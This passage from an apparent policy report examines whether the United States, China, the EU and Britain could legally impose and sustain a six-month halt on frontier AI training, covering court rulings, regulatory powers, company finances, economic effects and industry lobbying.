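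The D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas, who read the second statute as covering any supplier that might alter a product so that it refuses a function, whatever the supplier's motives. He also found that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term, not Anthropic's public statements, and that it could make a "clean break" without examining every use of Claude. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in the case, highlights the court's call for "more deference" on security assessments. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the statute to cover deliberate and deceptive sabotage.

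The conflict is partly due to the different statutes involved. Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But the two judges also disagreed, on much the same facts, about why the Pentagon had acted.

The Washington ruling may not last. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant it, because since 2018 the court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

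Katsas's opinion would help a government defend a halt, but perhaps less than it seems. It concerned what the Pentagon buys, and officials have more freedom as customers than as regulators. When the same court refused in April to suspend the designation, it also stressed that the country was in "an active military conflict", which is a stronger reason for judges to defer to the government than peace talks with a rival.

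A halt covering every developer would avoid some of the problems that made the Pentagon lose in court in California. No company could easily claim that officials were punishing it for its opinions. Companies would also have no right to individual hearings first, because courts do not normally require them for a rule that applies to a whole class.

Pretext would be a bigger danger. The Defense Production Act requires a defence purpose, and most of the bills before Congress require a safety one, so officials would be tempted to describe a diplomatic halt as a defence or safety measure. Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* argues that judges should reconcile two Supreme Court decisions. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the justices upheld a travel ban on security grounds despite the president's hostile remarks about Muslims. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019),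 they rejected the official reason for a census question because it was contrived. If a president announced a halt at a summit and the department then justified it as a way to protect power grids, the companies would rely on the census case and have a good chance of winning.

The choice of court could matter as much as the arguments. The leading developers would probably sue in California, where they are based. A new statute could send their challenges to Washington instead, as the AI Kill Switch Act would.

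### Weeks for an injunction, months for an answer

Judges can act quickly against a halt. The table counts the days from each order to the first ruling on whether to suspend it.

| Order | Issued | First ruling | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepwater drilling moratorium | 28 May 2010 | Blocked 22 June | 25 |
| Earlier stop-work order against Revolution Wind, one of the five wind farms | 22 August 2025 | Blocked 22 September | 31 |
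| Suspension of five wind farms | 22 December 2025 | Blocked between 12 January and 2 February | 21 to 42 |
| Anthropic designation, California case | 27 February 2026 | Blocked 26 March | 27 |
| Anthropic designation, Washington case | 3 March 2026 | Left in force 8 April | 36 |

Truman's seizure of the steel mills lasted only three weeks before a judge ruled against it. A company can ask for a temporary restraining order sooner, though judges often refuse. The developer of Coastal Virginia Offshore Wind asked for one on 29 December without success, but won an injunction on 16 January, according to the National Wildlife Federation.

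One successful lawsuit might not lift the halt for every developer. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges generally may not issue injunctions that protect people who have not sued, although it left open whether they can still set aside an agency's rule for everybody. An injunction for Larkfield alone would let it train while its rivals waited, and the rivals would file their own suits within days.

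The government can ask a higher court to suspend an injunction, and the Supreme Court granted many of these requests from the Trump administration in 2025. But such a request takes time and may fail. In the California case, the government appealed without seeking an emergency suspension, so the injunction remained in force for five months until Lin's final ruling.

Congress could remove much of this risk in a licensing law. During the Second World War, it let only one special court hear challenges to price controls and barred that court from suspending them while it considered a case. The Supreme Court upheld this in *Yakus v. United States* (1944). A similar clause for a short AI halt might survive, though the Court decided *Yakus* during a declared war.

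If judges refuse an injunction, the government may complete its halt without a court ever ruling on whether it was legal. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows that the D.C. Circuit expedited Anthropic's case but still took 200 days from petition to judgment, by which time a six-month halt would have expired. *Legion Legaltech* ended even sooner, when the government lifted the controls on Anthropic's models.

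An injunction that a higher court later reverses could do more damage to the talks. Suppose the president orders the halt on 1 February, the day negotiations open, and a judge blocks it on 25 February. With 55,000 chips, Larkfield could complete a training run twice the halt's size limit in six weeks, by 8 April. An appeals court might restore the halt in May, and the Supreme Court might uphold it the following year. But Larkfield would already have the new model and could keep using it, because the halt permits inference.

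## Do China, the European Union and Britain have stronger powers?

An American judge could undo a halt within weeks, but the Chinese government would not face this obstacle in its courts. China's Administrative Litigation Law, under which people sue the government, excludes acts of state in defence and foreign affairs, and an ordinary lawsuit does not normally suspend the decision it challenges. Officials in Beijing would still have to find out who was training which models, and get every city to enforce an order that might cost the city money.

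### China's written rules are about services

In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, and six other departments issued rules for generative AI services. A company that offers the public a service capable of influencing opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithms. By the end of March 2025 regulators had registered 346 generative AI services. Regulators can keep a product off the market by not completing its registration.

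*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) explains that regulators can also suspend a running service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the circumstances are serious. They normally issue warnings, public criticism and a deadline first. Under rules on human-like interactive AI, such as companion chatbots, which took effect on 15 July 2026, a provider that discovers a major security threat must itself limit or stop the service and keep the records.

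Perez describes these rules as designed to control information. None of them gives officials power over training, and the 2023 rules exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory could therefore train a frontier model for months before the rules applied to it.

China's data and network security laws give officials wide discretion over what to investigate, and let them suspend a company's business or revoke its licence for serious breaches. In July 2021, two days after the ride-hailing company Didi began selling shares in New York, the Cyberspace Administration opened a security review of it. App stores had to remove Didi's app, and the company could not sign up new users for about eighteen months, though it kept serving existing customers. Officials could open a similar review of an AI developer, which also handles huge amounts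 of data. But they would have to stretch these laws to forbid training, much as an American president would have to stretch the Defense Production Act.

### Pressure without a published order

Chinese officials often get what they want from a company without a formal order. They can summon its executives to a meeting, called an interview, and tell them what to change. The executives seldom refuse, because they know the same officials decide on the company's licences, listings and investigations.

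The Communist Party also has branches inside companies, as its constitution requires one wherever three or more members work. In a state-owned company the Party committee decides major questions, whereas in a private company it formally only guides and supervises. During a halt, Party members might be most useful for telling officials whether a training run had really stopped. The state sometimes buys a small stake in a company as well. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1 per cent of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, along with a seat on its board.

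State finance gives officials some control over start-ups that depend on public investment funds or subsidised computing. It matters less for ByteDance and Alibaba, which have large revenues of their own. DeepSeek built its early models with money from the hedge fund that founded it.

Restricting chip purchases is a stronger lever. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration had told large technology companies, including ByteDance and Alibaba, to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Some had planned to buy tens of thousands. Beijing was evidently willing to disadvantage its leading developers for a strategic aim, in this case less dependence on American chips. But such an instruction does not affect the chips companies already own.

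### How Beijing cancelled Ant's share sale

Ant Group runs Alipay, a payment service with about a billion users, and in 2020 it was about to complete the largest share sale in history. It planned to raise about $34 billion in Shanghai and Hong Kong, at a valuation of more than $300 billion. On 24 October its founder, Jack Ma, gave a speech in Shanghai accusing regulators of stifling innovation and banks of thinking like pawnshops.

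On 2 November four financial regulators summoned Ma and two Ant executives and published draft rules that would make online lenders hold more capital. The next day, two days before trading was due to start, the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing, saying the changed regulatory environment might leave Ant unable to meet the requirements for listing. Ant then froze the Hong Kong sale too.

Regulators made Ant restructure under central bank supervision. Ma gave up control in January 2023. In July, regulators ended the affair by fining Ant and its subsidiaries 7.1 billion yuan, nearly $1 billion. Ant then offered to buy back some of its shares at a valuation of about $79 billion, a quarter of what investors had expected in 2020.

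Many observers saw the cancellation of Ant's share sale as punishment for the speech. Regulators also had a real concern, because Ant had arranged about 1.7 trillion yuan of consumer loans and kept only about 2 per cent of them on its own books, leaving banks with most of the risk. Whatever their motive, they stopped the sale within a day of the meeting, and nobody sued. No American agency could do this to a company that large with so little fear of a lawsuit.

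The case is weaker evidence that officials could stop AI training. A share sale needs an exchange's approval, so officials could stop it by withholding that one permission, whereas a training run needs no such approval. Alipay kept operating the whole time, and Ant's engineers kept working. Ant has since released its own large AI models, so a Chinese halt would have to cover it too.

### What happened when China banned bitcoin mining

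China has once tried to stop a kind of computation, Bitcoin mining, nationwide. Bitcoin miners run warehouses of specialised chips to earn digital currency, and several provinces with cheap electricity had welcomed them. In May 2021 a committee of the State Council, China's cabinet, called for a crackdown. Within weeks Inner Mongolia, Xinjiang, Sichuan and other regions ordered miners to shut down.

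Researchers at Cambridge University use miners' internet addresses to estimate where bitcoin is mined. They put China's share of the world total at 46 per cent in April 2021, practically zero in July and August, and 22 per cent in September. The researchers thought that many miners had kept working through the summer while disguising their location.

A frontier training run would be harder to hide than a bitcoin mine, and far fewer Chinese companies can afford one. But inspectors looking for bitcoin miners only had to check whether the machines were on. If a halt allowed inference, inspectors would also have to check whether the machines were being used for training.

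China's local governments would have mixed motives for enforcing a halt. Cities compete for AI companies, and some hand out vouchers that pay for part of a start-up's computing. A mayor whose career depends on growth may be slow to report that the city's best-known company is still training. The leadership could overcome this by dismissing officials over violations, as it did during the COVID-19 pandemic, but it would have to treat the halt as a high priority for as long as the talks lasted. The foreign ministry's cool reply to the September calls for slower development suggests that the leadership does not yet see a halt as a high priority.

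Beijing would also have to deal with more companies than Washington would. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu, MiniMax and several others train large general-purpose models, and no single company or pair dominates. If a halt covered only the leaders, the next group might catch up quickly.

Many of these companies also publish their models' weights. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, calls such models easy to adopt and difficult to control once released. The Chinese government can tell Alibaba to stop training, but it cannot recall copies of Alibaba's models already on other people's computers, and developers abroad could keep improving them during a Chinese halt. Those developers would probably need a lot of computing power to improve a model beyond the best existing ones, so published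 models weaken a six-month halt less than a two-year one.

### The European Commission can remove a model from the market

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a clearer power over finished models than any American agency has. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may request a provider to do three things:

- comply with its duties under the Act;
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk across the Union;
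- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

According to Perez, a provider that fails to comply with such a request faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could have to pay €1.5 billion. The power took effect on 2 August 2026 and covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers* points out.

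The European Commission's guidance says that its AI Office, which supervises these models, will first hold technical talks with providers and may use its formal powers if the talks are not enough. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) describes withdrawal and recall as the last steps, for serious cases. The office may also hold a structured dialogue with a company before it requests a measure. If the company offers commitments in that dialogue, the Commission can make them legally binding, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* A company could offer to pause training, but the Commission could not force it to do so.

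None of the three measures is an order to stop training. The Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so an American company could withdraw from Europe and continue training in Texas. The Commission might still know about a run before it was finished, because a provider must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model's training will take more than 10²⁵ operations. Above that threshold, which is a tenth of the one used in the examples above, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

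The EU's code of practice comes closer to providing for a halt. Signatories promise to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. But the code is voluntary, Meta refused to sign it in 2025, and Perez stresses that each company judges the risks of its own model.

The European Union would probably need its member states to make European companies stop training. Member states remain responsible for national security, so an order to Mistral, the leading European developer, would have to come from the French government under French law. The Dutch government has other leverage, because it licenses exports of ASML's machines for making advanced chips. Refusing those licences would reduce the supply of chips in later years but would not stop any current training run.

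### Britain's emergency law and its takeover law

Britain has no frontier AI law. The government left a standalone AI bill out of its May 2026 legislative programme (Jones 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*). In November, the Commons committee listed ten gaps in the country's AI safety framework, including weak controls on training and internal use and the lack of any power to halt deployment.

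The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is the nearest British equivalent to American emergency statutes, and on paper it is much stronger. In an emergency, ministers can make regulations with the force of an Act of Parliament, including ones that prohibit specified activities or confiscate property without compensation. They could write one that banned training above 10²⁶ FLOP.

The conditions are strict, however. Ministers can use the powers only if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in the United Kingdom, or if war or terrorism threatens serious damage to its security. The need must be urgent, and existing law must be inadequate or too slow. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, so ministers would have to make new ones about once a month to sustain a six-month halt. Judges can also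 strike the regulations down. An AI system attacking hospitals might meet the test, but a timetable for diplomatic talks would not. Ministers did not use these powers even during the COVID-19 pandemic.

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers examine, block or unwind deals that give someone control over a company or an asset, including intellectual property. AI is one of the fields in which many buyers must notify the government first. In 2022 ministers used the Act to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. Ministers could attach conditions to a foreign investor's purchase of a British AI developer, perhaps even limits on training. They could not use the Act to restrict a developer that was not being acquired.

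Parliament is adding some powers through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Under amendments published in August, ministers could order companies in critical sectors, including data centres, to stop buying from a particular supplier or to disable its products, without publicly naming the supplier (Martin (2026), *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*). In October the government added a clause on AI. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their models and penalise those that refuse. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a narrower aim of learning how AI security incidents happen and preventing repeats, with details to follow in secondary legislation. Neither reading includes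 a power to ban training. The data centre provision could hurt a developer that rents computing power in Britain if ministers treated that developer as a dangerous supplier, but most frontier training takes place elsewhere.

Ministers disagree about going further, at least in tone. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published in October, AI minister Kanishka Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law to slow or regulate frontier AI because Britain might lose access to the best models. Officials also worry that the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, could lose its early access to American models if Britain creates a new regulator.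 Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

The fear of losing access has some basis. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, companies had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the EU. But Britain had no frontier AI law, so such laws cannot be the only cause.

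A British government that wanted a halt could get one faster than an American president could. On Saturday 12 April 2025, Parliament passed in a single day an Act that let ministers direct British Steel, whose Chinese owner was planning to close its last two blast furnaces. Truman had to give up the steel mills he had seized because Congress had passed no such law. A British government with a majority can get one through Parliament, and no British judge can strike it down. A British halt would also matter more than the size of the country's AI industry suggests, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. But an Act could stop researchers' work there more easily than it could stop training on Google's chips in America, and Google could move the work to its American staff.

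### Seven binding provisions out of forty

Perez compared forty AI laws, standards and company policies from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea, Vietnam and international bodies. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything: the EU's AI Act, the two sets of Chinese rules, two South Korean laws, Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence and a Californian law on labelling AI-generated content.

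Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, divides responsibility most completely. After a serious incident, the developer must fix, suspend or recall the system, and the authorities can also require it to do so. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency may request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Perez doubts that this would work in a real emergency, because no particular agency is responsible for it.

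All seven provisions concern a running system, a service, or a model's place on the market. Only voluntary promises cover development, such as OpenAI's commitment to halt further development of a model that reaches its highest risk level until the right safeguards are specified. A California bill, S.B. 1047, would have required companies to be able to shut down a training run, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Perez also found no instrument in force that covers the computing hardware or its power supply, which are the most obvious places to enforce a halt.

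The survey leaves out laws that were not written for AI, so it could not have counted the emergency statutes, the export rules used against Anthropic or the pressure that stopped Ant. It is good evidence that no government has yet written a law for stopping frontier training, but weaker evidence that no government could stop it.

### Can the other side deliver its companies?

| | Stop a release? | Stop training at home? | What could undo the order? |
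|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, as in June 2026 | Doubtful without a new law | A judge, within weeks |
| China | Yes, through registration or suspension | Probably, by private instruction | A change of policy, or weak local enforcement |
| European Union | Yes, under the AI Act | No, though member states might | The EU's courts |
| Britain | No general power | In an urgent emergency, or with a new Act | Judges for emergency regulations; only Parliament for an Act |

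China has far more power than the United States to order a halt, but the bitcoin ban suggests that it may be less reliable at enforcing the order everywhere, especially after the first few weeks. The common belief about authoritarian states confuses these two abilities. Democracies also differ, since the main obstacle to a halt in the United States is the lack of a statute, and Britain could pass one in a day.

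American negotiators should therefore focus less on whether Beijing has the legal power than on whether its leadership has committed itself. Officials could quickly give a dozen companies a private instruction, but they could also withdraw it quietly, and the Americans might never find out. A published order would be much better evidence of commitment, particularly if it named the companies, set the computing limit, put one agency in charge and threatened local officials with penalties. Abandoning such an order would embarrass the leadership, and foreign observers could compare its terms with what they saw.

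Chinese negotiators would have the opposite problem. They could read an American order, and any injunction against it, on the day it appeared, but the president could not assure them that the order would survive in court. They would have good reason to ask first for an Act of Congress or signed commitments from the companies. Even if both governments honestly said they meant to stop their developers, each would have reason to doubt that the other's had stopped until inspectors confirmed it.

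## Would commercial and investor pressure bring a halt down?

A president can lose a halt without losing in court. The White House can simply withdraw the order, and many people expect that business would soon make it do so. Their argument has four steps:

1. A halt would cost the AI companies a great deal of money.
2. Investors would lose too, and the losses would spread through the economy.
3. The companies and their investors would lobby to end the halt.
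4. The government would give in before the talks were over.

The argument fails if any of its steps fails. For example, a company might lose money and still prefer a halt to falling behind a rival, or a president might hear every complaint and still keep the halt in place. The order here is again a six-month ban on training above 10²⁶ FLOP that does not restrict inference.

### Six months in Anthropic's accounts

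Anthropic published its accounts in the autumn of 2026 because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the three months to September, 47 per cent more than in the previous quarter and about twelve times the figure a year earlier. Operating expenses were $17.5 billion, leaving an operating loss of $567 million. The net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly because of a non-cash accounting charge on convertible notes.

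Anthropic spends much more on developing models than on running them for customers. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company spent $9.7 billion on research and development in the first half of the year and $2.4 billion on serving customers. Kahn describes the $9.7 billion as computing and infrastructure, but *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives a lower figure for the company's total computing and infrastructure spending, so the $9.7 billion probably includes staff and other costs.

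During a halt, Anthropic could keep selling its current products and would spend less on research. The company blames its third-quarter loss mainly on compute bought under short-term contracts, which costs significantly more than compute under its long-term ones. It could let some of the short-term contracts lapse.

The table estimates the result under these assumptions:

- Revenue and costs start at their third-quarter level and stay there, except where the table says otherwise.
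- Research costs $9.7 billion over six months, as in the first half of the year, though the real figure has probably risen since.
- Anthropic can avoid a third of that cost, or $3.2 billion, while it keeps its researchers and pays for the compute it has already promised to buy.

| Assumption for six months | Revenue ($bn) | Operating costs ($bn) | Result ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat revenue, no savings | 34.0 | 35.0 | −1.0 |
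| Flat revenue, a third of research costs saved | 34.0 | 31.8 | +2.2 |
| Revenue down 20%, a third of research costs saved | 27.2 | 31.8 | −4.6 |
| No revenue at all, no savings | 0 | 35.0 | −35.0 |

The assumption of flat revenue may be too pessimistic. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by four Federal Reserve economists (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), finds that most American firms still use AI lightly or not at all, so Anthropic could win new customers with the models it already has. But a halt could also start a price war. Under the customer-only rule, Larkfield, the invented company, could offer its customers 100,000 chips instead of 40,000. If every developer did the same, prices would fall sharply. Anthropic already lost about $600 million of revenue to price cuts and discounts between the second and third quarters, and the 20 per cent fall in the table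 allows for a worse loss.

Even the costs in the table's bottom row would not bankrupt Anthropic. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that $70 billion of its future spending commitments fall due within twelve months. If half of that came due during the halt, and none of it overlapped with the costs in the table, Anthropic could pay both with no revenue and still have about $77 billion, provided its lenders honoured the credit line.

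Anthropic is better placed to withstand a halt than a company that has to raise new money every few months. Google and Meta are safer still, because advertising pays for their AI work.

The larger loss would be missed growth. If revenue rose by another 47 per cent in each of the next two quarters, Anthropic would take in about $62 billion, compared with $34 billion without growth. It probably would not grow that fast, as the company expects its growth rate to decline, and higher sales would bring higher costs. The $28 billion difference is therefore a fair upper estimate of the sales at stake over six months. The first step of the argument is true only in a limited sense, because a halt would cost the company a lot of money it hopes to make but might not reduce what it earns now.

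### What investors are paying for

Investors care mostly about how much Anthropic might earn in the future. The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026) cites press reports that the company hoped to raise about $100 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. That valuation is 22 to 29 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, which makes sense only if revenue keeps growing fast.

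If every future profit arrived six months late but was otherwise unchanged, and investors wanted a return of 12 per cent a year, the company's value would fall by about 5.5 per cent, or $83 billion to $110 billion. That is many times the operating loss in any realistic row of the table.

Shares would fall much further if investors doubted that the halt would end. Suppose they saw a 20 per cent chance that it would become permanent, and thought a permanent halt would halve the company's value. That risk alone would lower the share price by another 10 per cent. A believable end date would therefore protect investors more than paying the companies for their idle chips.

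Anthropic has promised to spend $895.4 billion in the coming years, mostly on compute and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports a further estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in compute payments outside that total. Anthropic owes much of the money whether or not it uses the chips, while many of its customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. It told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

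Less than a tenth of the $895.4 billion falls due in the first year, so a six-month halt would not cause a default by itself, but it could make suppliers and lenders nervous about later years. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) estimates that data centres could require investment of 3.6 per cent of GDP a year through 2032, and warns that a growing share of the money comes through forms of debt that hide the real risk. A lender to a half-built data centre can tolerate less delay than Anthropic can. If lenders stopped financing new sites, construction could slow even though the halt did not cover it.

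Outside shareholders have little formal power to make an AI developer resist a halt. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by its seven founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters put to shareholders. A trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects the majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the public interest against shareholders' profits. Google's founders hold just over half the votes in its parent company, and Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta.

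Investors can sell their shares or refuse to lend. But they could not easily replace a chief executive, whether that person went along with a halt or fought it, as Zuckerberg might.

### How much would the economy lose?

AI spending in the United States is large, but most estimates of its effect on national output are modest. Investment in data centres and their equipment now runs at about $840 billion a year, or 2½ per cent of GDP. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that the data-centre boom has raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent. The estimate is low because Furman assumes that 75 per cent of the extra spending goes on imports, which add nothing to American output.

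Rising share prices add about as much again, since people who feel richer spend more. Together the two effects have raised GDP by about 0.6 per cent and cut the unemployment rate by about 0.3 percentage points. Furman estimates that if the data-centre boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after, which would not amount to a recession.

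That scenario is harsher than a six-month halt, which would let companies go on building data centres and selling AI services. The Federal Reserve's model may still miss some effects of a bust, because it treats a bust as roughly a boom in reverse, and panics don't always work like that. Furman calls it one model and not the definitive truth.

Other forecasters mostly agree about the size of the danger. EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026) reports an estimate by Neil Shearing, Capital Economics' chief economist, that a retreat in AI investment would take about 0.3 percentage points off growth. His colleague Stephen Brown thinks long construction schedules would spread out the damage, as long as businesses and households keep buying AI services. A halt that permits inference would help them keep doing so.

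The highest estimate comes from Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo. He credits AI investment with 1.3 percentage points of recent growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). The economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. If Slok's figure applies to that quarter, growth without AI investment's contribution would still have been about 2.1 per cent.

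Some Americans would even gain from a halt. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* that housing investment fell at a rate of 3.3 per cent in that quarter as data centres crowded out home building. If data-centre construction slowed, home builders would find workers and loans more easily.

Friendly governments and American shareholders would have more reason to complain. Shearing expects a pullback to hurt Taiwan and South Korea more than the United States because they make the equipment, so Washington would hear from both governments as well as from its own companies. By Furman's count, seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the American stock market's value since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. A fall in their share prices would show up in millions of retirement accounts within days, long before anyone could measure an effect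 on jobs.

The argument's second step is therefore partly right. Investors could lose hundreds of billions of dollars on paper, but a short halt would probably do the wider economy little harm. A president may still react to the stock market before looking at the wider economy.

### The order that a phone call stopped

The best recent evidence that Washington yields to the AI industry comes from May 2026. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch President Trump sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. It canceled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the executives were already flying in.

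David Sacks had called the president that morning. One official said Sacks did so "unbeknownst to anybody" and "derailed" the order. He reportedly told Trump that some people in the industry feared a voluntary review of new models would turn into a licensing system, slow American development and hand China the lead. Trump told reporters he had postponed the order because he disliked parts of it and did not want to get in the way of America's lead.

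The order would have required almost nothing of the companies. Most of it told federal agencies to strengthen their own defences against cyberattacks, and its review of new models was voluntary. If a few calls could stop an order this weak, a halt on all frontier training looks hopeless.

The industry won a weaker rule on 2 June, when Trump signed a version that cut the review period from 90 days to 30. But ten days later his administration took the far harsher step of forcing Anthropic to withdraw two models, without relying on such a rule.

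Frazier and Rozenshtein conclude that AI policy under this administration depends on whom the president spoke to last. He did not hear only from the industry. By their account, a group around Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took the risks of frontier models seriously and wanted the order signed. Days before the cancelled ceremony, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures from Trump's movement had urged him to make testing of advanced models compulsory. Policy made this way is hard to rely on for even six months, but this does not show that the companies always get their way.

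Trump's tariffs are a closer test of how he responds to investors. He announced steep tariffs on most of the world on 2 April 2025, and the S&P 500 fell about 12 per cent over the next four trading days. On 9 April, after investors had also begun selling US government bonds, he suspended most of the country-by-country rates for 90 days. He said he had been watching the bond market.

He kept a 10 per cent tariff on most imports until the Supreme Court's ruling, though, and raised the rate on China. A halt would probably be in most danger in its first week, when prices fall fastest and nobody yet knows how far they will fall. An administration might get through that week if it had expected the fall and had decided beforehand which parts of the order it would never trade away.

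### Campaign money

AI companies and their investors began spending on the 2026 elections more than a year before the vote. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state laws on AI, started in August 2025 with over $100 million in pledges. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. By the end of that year it had raised $125 million. Meta set up its own political funds for state races.

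Money from the AI industry went to both sides. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards. One of Leading the Future's first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's RAISE Act and was running for Congress. The fund's advertisements attacked his earlier job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities, instead of his AI law. The result of such a race is weak evidence of what voters think of AI, and the choice of subject suggests that the fund did not expect a defence of the AI industry to win votes.

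Such money matters most to a member of Congress who fears a well-funded opponent, so it is a bigger obstacle to a licensing law than to a president's order. Even a company that supports regulation may resist a particular law. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, recalls that Anthropic opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required a way to shut down training, and later endorsed the much weaker SB 53. After lawmakers amended SB 1047, however, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

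Barnett expects AI companies to fight restraint as they grow richer, because the people who rise to lead them tend to believe in the benefits of advanced AI and stand to gain enormously from building it. He adds that companies could use their own models to sway public opinion, and cites a case in which an AI company apparently paid for an AI-generated news site that attacked its critics. He considers company influence reversible, but thinks society's dependence on AI would be difficult to undo because businesses, armed forces and households would have reorganised themselves around it.

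The government already depends on the companies to some extent. Singer points out, in a discussion with Leicht about what a slowdown would need, that AI companies have become central partners in American national security work despite the quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon. A company that supplies the Pentagon every day can easily make its complaints heard.

### The shipbuilders' man in Geneva

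Companies have paid someone to work against arms talks before. In June 1927 the United States, Britain and Japan met in Geneva to limit their cruisers and other smaller warships. Three American shipbuilders, Bethlehem, Newport News and American Brown Boveri, wanted orders for new cruisers and agreed to pay William Shearer, a publicist who campaigned for a bigger navy, $25,000 to attend.

Shearer gave American journalists naval statistics and stories hostile to Britain, and said openly that the talks should fail. They collapsed on 4 August. The public learned who had paid him only because he sued the three companies in 1929, seeking about $258,000 in addition to the roughly $51,000 they had already given him, and boasted of his part in the collapse. President Hoover denounced the companies' conduct, and the Senate opened an investigation, at which executives said they had hired him only as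 an observer.

Shearer probably exaggerated his own importance. The American and British delegations disagreed about cruisers before he started work. Britain wanted many light ones to protect its trade routes, while the US Navy wanted fewer, heavier ones that could cross the Pacific. Historians generally blame the failure on that dispute and on poor preparation. In 1930, a few months after the Senate hearings, the same three governments agreed on cruisers in London.

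The affair is still a useful warning for AI talks. A paid agent is most likely to succeed when the negotiators already disagree, because he can feed each side's suspicions without inventing them. An agent like Shearer could now work without attending the talks. He could give reporters evidence, true or false, that Chinese laboratories were still training models, and let Congress demand an end to the halt. The 1929 scandal also suggests requiring companies to disclose, while the talks are still going on, whom they pay to influence them.

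### Could the companies move abroad?

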